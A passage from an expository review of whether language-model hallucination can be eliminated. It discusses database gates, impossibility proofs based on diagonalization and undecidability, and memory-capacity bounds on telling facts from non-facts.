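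The Licensing Oracle checks a language model's claims against a database of 118,047 facts about US rivers, which its developers built. Each fact is stored as a subject, a relation and an object, such as a river, "length" and a number of metres. The model receives the relevant part of the database and drafts an answer, and another program extracts the draft's claims in the same three-part form. The Oracle then checks that each claim is in the database and obeys seven rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If any claim fails, the user sees "I don't know".

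Ackermann and Emanuilov report a false-answer rate of zero on questions whose answers the database didn't support. Their system correctly answered 89.1% of the river questions and 89.0% of 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another. Every answer it gave was correct, so it must have abstained on the remaining 11% or so. Ordinary retrieval without the gate scored 89.5% on the river questions, so the gate barely changed the number of right answers but replaced wrong ones with abstentions.

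The zero error rate is less impressive than it sounds because it follows largely from the system's design. Only claims in the database can pass, and the same database is the answer key, so no claim that passes can count as an error. The answers are only as accurate as the database, and a language model filled in about 15% of its attributes. The gate also rejected only half of the claims that broke its rules. Since every claim that passes must be in the database, the other half may have matched faulty entries.

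The evaluation also assumed that the program extracted every claim perfectly. In practice, a claim it missed would go unchecked, and one it misread could match the wrong entry. Proof assistants have the same translation problem, but it is probably harder in ordinary English. The system also can't combine several facts into a new conclusion, handle facts that change over time, or ask which of several rivers called Colorado the user means.

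### Which kinds of elimination are within reach

All of these methods can come close to zero error under the right conditions, but the conditions and the costs are very different:

| Method | What it guarantees | Kind of elimination | Cost in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Errors become rarer with every extra vote, if the right answer is the most common one | Nearly complete in a bounded domain, such as a fixed procedure | None, but several times the computation |
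| Conformal filtering | On average, at most a share α of answers contain a false claim | None, since α stays above zero | About half of all claims on biographies at an 80% target |
| Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Complete for formal statements | Everything that nobody can formalise or prove |
| Database gate | Every extracted claim matches the database | Complete in a bounded domain, if the database and the extraction are correct | About 11% of the river questions, and everything outside the database |

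None of these outside checks eliminates hallucination on typical questions. To do that, a check would have to reach any chosen error rate without answering fewer questions. Conformal filtering comes closest to this standard because it lets the user choose the error rate, but a lower rate means a shorter answer or none.

If abstaining is allowed, however, a perfect gate would avoid false answers on every possible question, as would the database and calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe. Developers could widen the gate's coverage by adding more databases and a proof assistant, and sending each question to whichever could settle it. That coverage might be enough for a railway enquiry desk, though not for a general chatbot.

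## Proofs that hallucination is inevitable for any computable model

Several papers claim to prove that every language model must hallucinate. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) concludes that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world", whatever the model's design, training or prompts. The proof's conditions are very strict. The model has to answer every question, an adversary may choose what the truth is, and one wrong answer anywhere counts as failure. The proof is therefore compatible with a database gate that never contradicts its database because it abstains whenever it can't confirm a claim.

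### A truth built to defeat every model

Xu and colleagues use a simplified world in which each question is a string of characters and a function f gives its only correct answer. A language model is also a function, and it always produces an answer in a finite number of steps. Both functions are computable, meaning that some program could calculate them. The model learns from examples of questions and their correct answers. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, there is at least one question it would get wrong.

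The proof uses diagonalization, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose a program can list all the models of some kind, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and that a second list contains every possible question. Here are invented answers from the first four models:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
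|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Truth, f | no | yes | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses each answer on the diagonal, so model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on for every model on the list. The function f is computable, as required, because a program can compute f for question n by running model n on it and giving a different answer.

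In a second version of the proof, every model on the list gets infinitely many questions wrong. This version allows any string as an answer and defines the correct answer to question n as one that none of the models from 0 to n gave. Model 3, for example, gets question 3 and all later questions wrong. Since the list can consist of one model and its training stages, for every computable model there is some computable truth about which it gets infinitely many questions wrong.

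Because f is computable, some program answers every question about it correctly. That program can't be on the list, because f differs from every model on the list, so no program can list all the computable models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) wrongly concludes that a program can list them all because they are countable. The diagonal argument does work for narrower classes, such as models whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues point out that this class includes every current model.

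### Who chooses the truth

Xu and colleagues extend their result to the real world by arguing that the formal world is part of it. But a model that would be wrong if the truth were different isn't necessarily wrong about the actual truth. If GPT-6 Astra came first on the list, the second version of the proof would define the truth so that Astra got every question wrong, including the capital of France. Those errors would not be evidence of how accurate Astra actually is.

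In another of their theorems, a model sees how some items are ranked and must say which of two new items comes first. The proof defines the ranking to contradict whatever the model answers. Xu and colleagues describe such orderings as an abstraction of film rankings and chronologies, but the dates of two battles don't depend on a model's answer. The theorem does show that examples alone can't settle the order of new items, so a model that has to answer may be wrong. In a related experiment, the scoring rule would have accepted "unknown" as the answer to every question about new items, but no model passed that way. Models tended to give inconsistent answers, such as "unknown" to one statement and "true" to its reverse.

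*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) adapts the proof to models that assign probabilities to answers. For the question on which the proof depends, it counts every answer as correct except the model's most probable one. Few real questions are like that. A question about a birthday, for example, has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones.

The correct answer to some real questions depends on what the model says. Suppose someone asks a model, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" and allows only yes or no. If the model says yes, it is wrong because it didn't answer "no". If it says no, it is also wrong, because it did. Diagonalization can therefore force a model to make an error in the real world as well as in a formal one, at least when the model has to answer and can't avoid the error by abstaining.

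Xu and colleagues also prove that a model can learn the true function without any remaining errors if that function is known to belong to a class that a program can list. One way is to go through the candidate functions in order and always use the first that fits the examples so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true one disagrees with it somewhere, so a suitable finite set of examples rules them all out. However, there may be no way to tell when the learner has reached the true function.

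### Undecidable problems

Some families of questions are hard enough to force errors without an adversary. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Each question has a fixed answer, but no program can answer all of them correctly, so the family is called undecidable. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, treats it as standard background that any computable system that must say yes or no to every question in an undecidable family will get at least one wrong. It must in fact get infinitely many wrong, because a table of corrections could fix any finite number of errors and produce a perfect program, which is impossible.

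Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* that every stage of building and using a model, from collecting training data to checking the finished answer, has a non-zero probability of hallucination because of undecidability and related limits.

Banerjee and colleagues consider a model that outputs the claim that some true facts are missing from its training data. If the claim is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, the model can't verify it from the data, and they count that as a hallucination too. But on the usual definition a true statement is not a hallucination, and this claim is plainly true of any real training set.

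For retrieval, Banerjee and colleagues consider whether a program could decide, for any model and any answer, whether the model accepts only that answer. They try to show that such a program would also solve the acceptance problem, a close relative of the halting problem. Their published reduction fails when a model accepts the right answer along with others. Altering the model first so that it rejects every other answer easily fixes this, so the problem is undecidable. But the result is about predicting what arbitrary programs do, and it doesn't apply to finding a birthday in a finite database, which is decidable because a program can read every entry. They reuse the same problem for working out what a user meant, and the same objection applies.

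Banerjee and colleagues' main argument starts from the fact that transformers, given enough memory, can simulate any computer program, so no general method can predict whether one will stop writing. They infer that a model can't determine in advance what it will write, that it can therefore write anything, and that it can therefore write falsehoods. But a program can be unpredictable and still be limited in what it can write. For example, a program could search for a proof of a conjecture and print it only after Lean's kernel has accepted it. There may be no way to predict whether the program will ever print anything, but it will never print an invalid proof. Chat software usually limits the length of a response, which guarantees that the model stops but doesn't make the text true.

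### Infinitely many errors at a negligible rate

A system that must get infinitely many questions wrong may still err only on questions that almost nobody asks. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) base their reply to Xu and Banerjee on this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often, though this truth is no longer computable. They then prove that the probability of an error can still be made arbitrarily small.

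A system can answer infinitely many questions wrongly and still rarely make an error in use. Suppose that question 0 comes up half of the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a system answers questions 0 to 19 correctly and all the others wrongly, the questions it gets wrong have a combined probability of (1/2)²⁰, so it errs only about once in a million uses.

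The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that memorises its training examples and returns a blank for any question not among them. The examples come from the same distribution as users' questions, and their answers are always acceptable. As the number of examples grows, users ask fewer questions that aren't in the training set, so the program's chance of failing falls towards zero. This works for any fixed truth, including one designed to defeat computable models. Suzuki and colleagues count a blank as a hallucination, but it could equally count as an abstention. The program would then never say anything false, and the share of questions it answered would approach 100%.

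It would also need an enormous amount of data. Suppose that 99.5% of questions have at most 50 characters, using only 26 letters and spaces. To be 99% sure of a failure rate below 1%, the formula in the proof requires more than 10⁷⁷ examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can avoid exponential growth in the number of examples in the worst case, where knowing the answer to one question may not help the program answer another. Real questions have patterns that a model can learn, so Suzuki and colleagues expect practical systems to need much less data.

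The theorem also assumes that the truth stays fixed, whereas a memorised answer to "Who is the prime minister?" eventually becomes wrong, so it is not a plan for building a reliable chatbot. But it does establish that the diagonal argument can't explain why today's models make as many errors as they do. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the cause must be the data or the algorithm. They compare the remaining errors to the small failure probabilities that engineers accept when compressing data, but concede that whether the errors matter depends on the application.

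### What a system that never errs must leave unanswered

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but say that any model that answers some unseen questions will hallucinate "in some formal world". By this standard, a calculator that gives 11 for 3 + 8 hallucinates, because someone could define a formal world in which the answer is 12.

More usefully, Imamura asks how large a class of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer if it may abstain but must never be wrong. In one example, the system should say yes to every statement of arithmetic that a standard set of axioms proves and no to every statement they refute, and it may abstain on the rest. No program that always finishes can answer all the required questions correctly, even though the axioms settle each one.

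To see why, suppose that a program F does this. A programmer can write a second program, D, that contains a copy of F and has access to its own code. D asks F about the statement "D prints 'no'". If F replies yes, D prints "yes". If F replies no or abstains, D prints "no". There are three possibilities:

- F says yes. D prints "yes", so the statement is false and F is wrong.
- F says no. D prints "no", so the statement is true and F is wrong.
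- F abstains. D prints "no", so the statement is true. It is also provable, since a proof only has to list the steps that D took.

F can avoid an error only by abstaining, but then it fails to answer a question that the axioms settle. Logicians call the provable and refutable statements computably inseparable, because no program that always halts can accept every provable statement and reject every refutable one. Running D shows what it prints, so a second system could cover this question, but a similar program would expose a gap in that system too, however often the system is extended this way.

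The result assumes that the system always finishes. A program that searches for a proof and a refutation at the same time will eventually answer correctly any question that has either, but it will run forever on a question that has neither, and a user who is still waiting can't tell whether an answer will come.

Some areas of mathematics don't have this obstacle. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is decidable, so a program could in principle determine whether any statement in it is true. However, Xu and colleagues cite a proof that the time required grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. A system with limited time would still have to abstain on some long statements.

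*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for arithmetic problems in which the same number can be written in different ways. According to a summary in the LessWrong post *Two Mathematical Perspectives on AI Hallucinations*, an AI that tries to answer every version consistently will be wrong infinitely often. An AI that can say "I don't know" can avoid wrong answers, and its computing time affects how often it abstains.

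### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves a different kind of theorem, about how the parts of a model combine what they know. A perfect answer would have four properties:

- Truthful reporting: each part reports its knowledge accurately.
- Semantic information conservation: the answer shows no more confidence than the parts supplied.
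- Participation: every relevant source of knowledge contributes.
- Knowledge-constrained optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz treats the parts as bidders in an auction, each competing to influence the answer, and applies an existing theorem from economics. The four properties can't all hold when the parts compete over a fact they share, but this conflict disappears if they don't compete. Two other versions of the theorem, each with its own conditions, cover parts that report probabilities and the additions inside a transformer.

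In Karpowicz's example, a model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not about how the talks ended. It could invent a 15% tariff cut, which would satisfy the user but be false. It could also say that the countries were negotiating and that it has no information about the outcome. That answer is true and uses all the information the model has, and its only fault is that it may not satisfy the user.

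"Hallucination" here means excess confidence, and Karpowicz says that the theorem doesn't prove any output false. An overconfident answer may still be right. In the transformer version, the amount of excess confidence also depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts, so it can change while the output stays the same. The theorem usefully describes design trade-offs, but it doesn't rule out a system that makes no false statements.

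### Other machines and people

The computability proofs don't depend on anything specific to language models. Imamura notes that a system could be neural, symbolic, statistical or a mixture, because only its inputs and outputs matter. The proofs therefore can't support the claim in *Incentives or Ontology?* that the transformer causes hallucination, since they would apply equally to any other computable design.

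A model combined with a fixed database is still a computable function, so an adversary free to choose any ground truth could still make it hallucinate. The database helps only if the truth has to agree with it, which limits what the adversary can choose. Outside tools therefore help less than Xu and colleagues suggest when they say that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply to a model with external knowledge, because such a model learns about the truth from more than training examples.

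If a computer could, in principle, simulate a brain, the proofs also apply to human answers. Even if it could not, a person who must reply yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" will be wrong. People normally avoid such errors by refusing to answer, and *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* makes the same point about human intelligence in general. The proofs therefore give no reason to think that machines must be less reliable than people.

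*Two Mathematical Perspectives on AI Hallucinations* speculates that many questions people disagree about, such as moral dilemmas, may be undecidable, leaving everyone to "hallucinate answers". This stretches the term "undecidable". A single yes-or-no question with a correct answer is never undecidable in the halting problem's sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gets it right. Some statements can't be proved or refuted from particular axioms, but a system can truthfully say so. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms don't settle.

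### Why the proofs set no floor on everyday errors

The proofs show that a system that has to answer every possible question will hallucinate on some of them. A system that may abstain can avoid every false answer, but by Imamura's theorem it can't also answer every question that has a provable answer. Hallucination can still be eliminated in a bounded domain such as a timetable, which has finitely many entries that a program can check. The proofs also don't rule out an arbitrarily low error rate on typical questions, and the theorem of Suzuki and colleagues shows that this is possible in principle with enough good data about a fixed truth.

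People often read more into these proofs than they show. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes from the existence of infinitely many errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which confuses how many questions a system gets wrong with how often people ask them. Yona and colleagues list the results of Xu and Banerjee under the heading "The Theoretical Ceiling" in a paper about short factual questions. Those questions have fixed answers that fit in a table, so neither diagonalization nor the halting problem prevents a system from getting them right.

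Experiments by Xu and colleagues also suggest that ordinary errors have other causes. The researchers asked models from 2023 and 2024 to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model with limited time must eventually fail. But the best models succeeded only up to six letters, failing long before any limit on computation required it. The full list for seven letters has just 128 strings, or 896 characters, well within the amount of text they could handle.

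The computability proofs don't give an error rate, so they don't set a minimum for how often models err in everyday use. They would apply even to a model that erred once in a billion questions. They apply equally to GPT-6.1 Terra and its predecessor, although Terra gave about a third as many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. The statistical minimum for base models does give a rate, but Kalai and colleagues derive it from calibration and missing facts, not from computability.

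## The argument from abstraction: lossy memory

The computability proofs don't rule out a system that answers from a fixed table of facts. But a table takes up memory, and a model has a limited amount of it. Some writers conclude that hallucination is the price of intelligence. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence needs abstraction, so a system has to learn general concepts and rules instead of recording every case.
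2. Abstraction discards detail.
3. A system that still has to answer fills in the missing detail with something typical.
4. Typical details are sometimes false, so an intelligent system hallucinates.

For example, a model may have learned a lot about suspension bridges without retaining the opening date of one particular bridge. If asked for the date, it gives one that is plausible for a bridge of that kind.

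In *It HAS to hallucinate*, Mishra (2024), who works on education and technology, reaches this conclusion from what ChatGPT can do. Mishra had it write a mathematical proof in verse with a subtle mistake, which seems to require concepts of a proof, a poem and a good mistake. Mishra writes that concepts "smudge details to get at a deeper or broader representation", so models that have them will hallucinate "by necessity".

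Kim (2025), in *Hallucination as an Inevitable Byproduct of Intelligence in Large Language Models*, puts the same idea in terms of lossy compression, which stores information in less space than exact recall needs. Kim compares the way models fill gaps to the way people reconstruct memories, and warns that eliminating hallucination might also destroy a model's ability to generalise. In a follow-up, *Hallucination-Informed Intelligence* (2025), Kim argues that lossless abstraction could not remove hallucination, because Kolmogorov complexity, Chaitin's incompleteness theorem and Shannon's entropy limit force any sufficiently intelligent system to lose information.

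### What the three theorems prove

Shannon's limit is the smallest average number of bits that can store a message exactly. A fact with ten equally likely answers takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) gives the example of a 160-bit memory, which can hold about 48 such facts without error. If a system has to fit 50 facts into that memory and answer a question about each, at least 1.1% of its answers will be wrong. With 500 facts, at least 65% will be wrong. The limit therefore forces errors only when the facts need more space than the system has and the system has to answer.

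The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Most random texts have no program much shorter than the text itself, so no abstraction will make a list of random phone numbers much shorter. Because the program has to print the text exactly, Kolmogorov complexity measures how much memory perfect recall requires, and a system with enough memory can recall the text perfectly.

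By Chaitin's theorem, any consistent formal system of the usual kind has some number L such that the system can never prove that any particular text has a complexity above L, even though all but finitely many texts do. The system leaves those truths unproved but doesn't prove anything false in their place, which looks more like abstention than hallucination.

None of the three theorems shows that abstraction itself loses information. Someone who knows that English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", and also knows every irregular verb, has a useful abstraction and has lost nothing. Detail is lost only when there is no room to store the exceptions.

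*Do You Remember?* (2026) proposes that hallucination is proportional to how much the compression loses and to how much freedom the system has when it fills the gaps. It concludes that post-training and fact-checking treat only symptoms. But if the two quantities multiply, a system that leaves the gaps unfilled has no freedom and should not hallucinate.

There is a better reason to think that limited memory causes false statements. The figure of 48 facts leaves out the memory needed to record which facts are stored, and a system needs that record to abstain on all the others.

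### Telling facts from non-facts

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) calculate how much memory a model needs to distinguish the facts it was trained on from other statements. They imagine a huge set of plausible statements, of which a tiny share are facts in the model's training data. The facts follow no pattern, so the model can't infer one from another. It gives every statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. Any statement that wasn't in the training data counts as a non-fact, even if it is true.

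This last rule makes the task easier. The statistical argument of Kalai and colleagues depends on facts missing from the training data, but here the model has seen every fact that counts, and rejecting everything else is always correct. If the model still accepts false statements, missing data can't be the reason.

Ordinary software does the same job with a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970. The filter starts as a row of bits that are all 0. To store an item, a program calculates several positions from the item's text and sets the bits there to 1. To check an item later, it looks at the same positions and accepts the item if every bit there is 1. Stored items always pass this check, but an item that was never stored can also pass if other items happen to have set all of its bits. These false acceptances are more common when the filter has less memory.

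Guo and Li's main theorem gives the minimum memory for any system of this kind, including a neural network. Let K(x) be the share of facts that receive the score x, and N(x) the share of non-facts that do. When facts are a vanishingly small share of the candidates, the memory needed is:

bits per fact = sum over all scores x of K(x) · log₂(K(x) / N(x))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of scores. The divergence is zero if facts and non-facts get the same scores, which takes no memory, and it grows as the scores become easier to tell apart. The minimum for a given standard of accuracy is the smallest divergence among all pairs of score sets that meet it.

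If the model only accepts or rejects each statement, the formula is simpler. Let r be the share of facts that it accepts and f the share of non-facts that it wrongly accepts:

bits per fact = r · log₂(r/f) + (1 − r) · log₂((1 − r)/(1 − f))

With full recall, r is 1 and the cost is just log₂(1/f). Such a memory has narrowed the search for the facts to a fraction f of all the candidates, and every halving takes one more bit per fact. The formula gives:

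| Facts accepted | Non-facts accepted | Bits per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 90% | none | unlimited |

Forgetting a tenth of the facts saves surprisingly little memory. At a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000, it reduces the average memory needed from 10.0 bits per fact to 8.5, counting the forgotten facts. Of the 1.5 bits saved, 1 comes from storing a tenth fewer facts, and the rest comes from being free to drop the facts that are hardest to fit.

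A question usually has many wrong answers, so even a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000 can add up. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person the model has never seen, and the model checks all 365 dates and gives one if any passes. If each date has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, at least one will pass 31% of the time. Getting this down to 1% takes about 15 bits per fact.

### Why the errors are confident

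Guo and Li prove that neither forgetting some facts nor giving doubtful statements middling scores is the best use of a model's limited memory if its scores are graded with a logarithmic penalty, as in training. The penalty is −ln x for a fact with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact with score x.

The best solution gives every fact the same high score. Most non-facts get a score of 0, but a share q of them get the same score as the facts. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so with 2 bits per fact, a quarter of non-facts get the facts' score. With 10 bits, about one in 1,000 do.

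This happens because rejecting non-facts takes almost no memory. Almost every candidate is a non-fact, so the model can reject by default and use its memory to make the facts stand out. If a false statement matches everything the model has kept about the facts, the model can't distinguish it from them. Lowering the score of all matching statements would reduce the penalty on the false ones but increase it on every fact. Forgetting a fact altogether means giving it a score of 0, which makes the logarithmic penalty infinite.

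A confidence threshold can't repair this solution, because a threshold high enough to reject the false statements would also reject all the facts.

But the result depends on the grading rule. Under accept-or-reject grading, a model can forget facts, which is the assumption in the lower rows of the table. Pretraining does use a logarithmic penalty, so Guo and Li's assumption is reasonable there. It is less obviously right for post-training, where a developer can penalize false answers much more heavily than missing ones.

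### Random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li tested the prediction on very small transformers. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the non-facts were other random strings. The three networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, or roughly half a parameter to two per fact. Each learned to give high scores to the facts and low scores to non-facts, with a fresh batch of non-facts at every training step.

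As predicted, the networks gave some non-facts the same high scores as the facts. The scores carried about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the networks' error rates. When the researchers penalised errors on facts more heavily, the networks recognised the facts better but accepted many more false strings.

When facts made up 0.3% of the candidates and both kinds of error had equal weight, that minimum was 1.6 bits per fact. According to the theory, this corresponds to about a third of the non-facts looking like facts. Guo and Li repeated the test with facts making up 3% and then 30% of the candidates. The pattern held, but the results matched the theory less closely at 30%.

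A pretrained model behaved the same way. The researchers added small trainable adapters to Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and trained it to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. To make the false ISBNs plausible, they took the first four digits from real ones, chose the next eight at random and calculated a valid check digit. In all twelve runs, the information in the scores was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining made the model learn faster but didn't improve the final trade-off between the two kinds of error, even for ISBNs.

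These experiments confirm the pattern of errors when memory is very scarce. In one ISBN run, the scores carried 3.4 bits per fact, while distinguishing 10,000 ISBNs from every plausible fake would take roughly 18. The networks were also classifiers that had to score every statement and couldn't answer "I don't know". So we can't tell from these results how many of a chatbot's false answers are caused by limited memory.

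### The price of an exact list

The table says that accepting no non-facts takes unlimited memory. This is true only in the limit, where the number of candidates grows forever. For a finite set, the model can store an exact list of the facts, and the cost is easy to work out. There are C(u, n) ways to choose n facts from u candidates, so an exact list takes log₂ C(u, n) bits, or approximately:

bits per fact = log₂(u/n) + 1.44

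For a million facts among a trillion candidates, this comes to 21.4 bits per fact, or 2.7 megabytes for the whole list. Accepting one non-fact in a million would save at most 2 bits per fact and would let through about a million false statements.

A language model could easily hold that much. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on random data and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the list would need 6 million parameters. The storage needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, since a thousand times as many candidates add only 10 bits per fact.

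With a finite set, forgetting also becomes a practical way to avoid false statements. A model that keeps half of the million facts exactly and drops the rest needs 11.2 bits for each of the original million. If it used the same memory to recognise all of them, it would also accept more than 400 million non-facts. Full recall is optimal in Guo and Li's analysis because of how they count errors, but a pharmacist might well prefer a model that stores half the facts and accepts no false ones.

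### Does lost detail have to be replaced?

The weakest premise in the informal argument is that a system has to fill in what it has lost. Someone who has forgotten the year a bridge opened can say "in the 1930s", or say that they don't remember. The decade also takes fewer bits to store than the exact year, 3.3 instead of 6.6 if the bridge could have opened in any year of a century. An abstraction that has lost the year may still support a true statement about the decade.

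Models can learn to abstain, as the abstention training described earlier shows. Guo and Li don't deny this, but they argue that any rule for abstaining, whether it uses raw probabilities, calibrated confidence or several stages of checking, still accepts some statements and rejects others, so the same formula applies. With a stricter threshold, the model accepts fewer false statements, but it must then either use more memory or reject more of the facts it knows.

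This is a good reply to anyone who expects abstention to have no downside. But it doesn't show that an intelligent system has to hallucinate, since it allows a model to trade false answers for missing ones. It also applies to the best possible system with a given amount of memory, and existing models may be well short of that. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, gave far fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor and somewhat more right ones. A stricter threshold alone can't add right answers, so the new model must have had better stored knowledge or better confidence scores.

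Guo and Li also agree that outside memory, such as a search engine or a database, removes the limit.

### Competition for memory

If an exact list of a million facts takes so little room, one might ask why a model with hundreds of billions of parameters should ever run short. Guo and Li answer that most of a model's memory isn't available for such facts. Training methods that help a model generalise also discourage it from memorising individual examples. And grammar, reasoning and other regularities compete with random facts for the same space:

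memory for random facts ≤ total memory − memory used for structure

Training tends to favor structure over individual facts because structure helps predict nearly every sentence, whereas someone's birthday helps with very few. Guo and Li cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was only about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times in the training text. A model with 7.2 million parameters fabricated nearly everything about them. Neither model abstained when it lacked a fact, although the training text presumably contained no examples of abstaining.

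Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, develop this into the closest thing to a proof of the abstraction argument. (This is the same Guo as in Guo and Li.) In their model of the world, some facts are arbitrary and others follow from them by rules. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. They prove that, at full recall, a language model's total memory must be at least the sum of the memory it uses to learn the rules, the memory it uses to remember which examples appeared in training, and log₂(1/f) bits for each arbitrary fact. A model of fixed size that learns more rules may therefore have to accept more false statements about arbitrary facts.

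Their experimental results are consistent with the theory. They trained small transformers on such facts, lowered the acceptance threshold until every true fact passed, and counted the false statements that also passed. With the number of training facts held constant, more false statements passed as the number of rules rose from 16 to 256 to 6,400. Larger models accepted fewer false statements. The researchers acknowledge that the theory doesn't predict how training will divide up a model's memory.

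Abstraction can also reduce errors. A model that knows the grandmother rule doesn't have to store each grandmother separately, which leaves more room for facts that no rule covers. Wang and colleagues calculate the benefit for a 160-bit memory and 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each. If the system stores 250 unrelated facts, its error rate over all the questions is at least 88%. If each of the 250 facts answers ten questions, the minimum falls to 72%. They saw a similar effect in language models trained on invented facts. The models could answer more questions before their accuracy broke down if the answers shared underlying facts.

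Abstraction both uses and saves memory, so whether it leads to more hallucination depends on which effect is larger. It saves a great deal of memory for regular subjects such as arithmetic but almost none for birthdays.

It is also unclear how tight the limit is for the largest models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The largest models now have that many parameters, but developers are unlikely to train on a whole corpus 100 times, and Wikidata covers only part of what people ask about. Usable memory can also be much smaller than a parameter count suggests. The adapters in Guo and Li's experiments stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter, compared with about 2 for the small networks trained from scratch. Nobody has published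 a measurement of how much memory a leading model uses for rare facts, and without one, the theorem can't be used to work out what share of the model's errors come from lack of space.

### A problem of format instead of size

In *Language Without Propositions*, the philosopher Mácha (2026) argues that models hallucinate because they have no internal unit that corresponds to a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. Mácha doesn't think memory is the main problem. The paper starts from the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that a language model contains nothing corresponding to the proposition that the capital of France is Paris, only blends of things that tend to occur together.

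Mácha separates this "truth representation problem" from the "truth source problem", which is that neither the training text nor the user is a reliable guide to the facts. A model trained only on true sentences would still have the representation problem, because it could recombine their words into a false sentence and nothing inside it would mark that sentence as false.

The best evidence for this view comes from attempts to edit single facts. Mácha describes an experiment in which researchers corrected a model that had named Namibia as the capital of Namibia. The correction worked, but it also made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. Facts in a language model overlap in the same parameters, so changing one can damage others, whereas changing one entry in a database leaves the rest intact.

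Another philosopher, David Chalmers, is more optimistic about finding propositions inside models. He relies partly on the idea that we can infer a speaker's beliefs from what the speaker says and does. Mácha objects that this works only if most of what the speaker says is true, and that models hallucinate too pervasively to meet that condition. The second claim is hard to accept now that the best model answers most of AA-Omniscience's questions correctly.

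The success of probes also counts against the stronger form of the diagnosis, as do the features for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found. Mácha discusses similar research but regards such features as after-the-fact reconstructions, since the model has no dedicated place for each proposition. That may be right, but a signal can influence what the model writes without having a dedicated place.

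A system also doesn't need to represent truth to avoid falsehood. A pocket calculator gives correct sums without any concept of truth. Likewise, a language model behind a database gate can avoid falsehood even if it is as indifferent to truth as Mácha says. Representing truth is therefore at most a necessary condition for avoiding hallucination in a model that works alone, not in every system, as Mácha claims.

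As a remedy, Mácha proposes giving each basic proposition its own direction in the model's vector space, independent of all the others, so that engineers could change one fact without disturbing the rest. The idea revives logical atomism, the early twentieth-century programme in which Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein tried to build up language from independent elementary propositions. Wittgenstein later gave it up, and Mácha presents the new version as a research programme that nobody has yet shown to be feasible.

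It would also bring back the problem of memory. A space can have only as many fully independent directions as it has dimensions. The vectors in the Qwen model that Guo and Li used have 2,048 dimensions, so they have room for 2,048 such propositions. A million propositions would need a million dimensions. Engineers can fit in many more directions if they let them overlap slightly, but overlap makes one fact interfere with another in today's models.

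## The argument from synthesis: saying anything new risks saying something false

A model with unlimited memory could keep every sentence of its training text, so it would escape the argument from lossy memory. But people also want statements that no training document contains, such as a summary of this morning's meeting or an explanation for an odd laboratory result. Some writers think that this demand alone makes hallucination unavoidable:

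1. A useful model has to produce statements it never saw.
2. The process that produces new truths also produces new falsehoods.
3. Removing the falsehoods therefore removes the new truths too.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* calls creativity and factuality "fundamentally at odds in probabilistic language generation". Its argument relies heavily on the temperature setting, which makes text more varied and less reliable as it rises. But the fact that one setting changes both doesn't prove that they can't change separately. Even at temperature 0, a model writes sentences that nobody has written before whenever it translates a new email.

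### Innovation and hallucination

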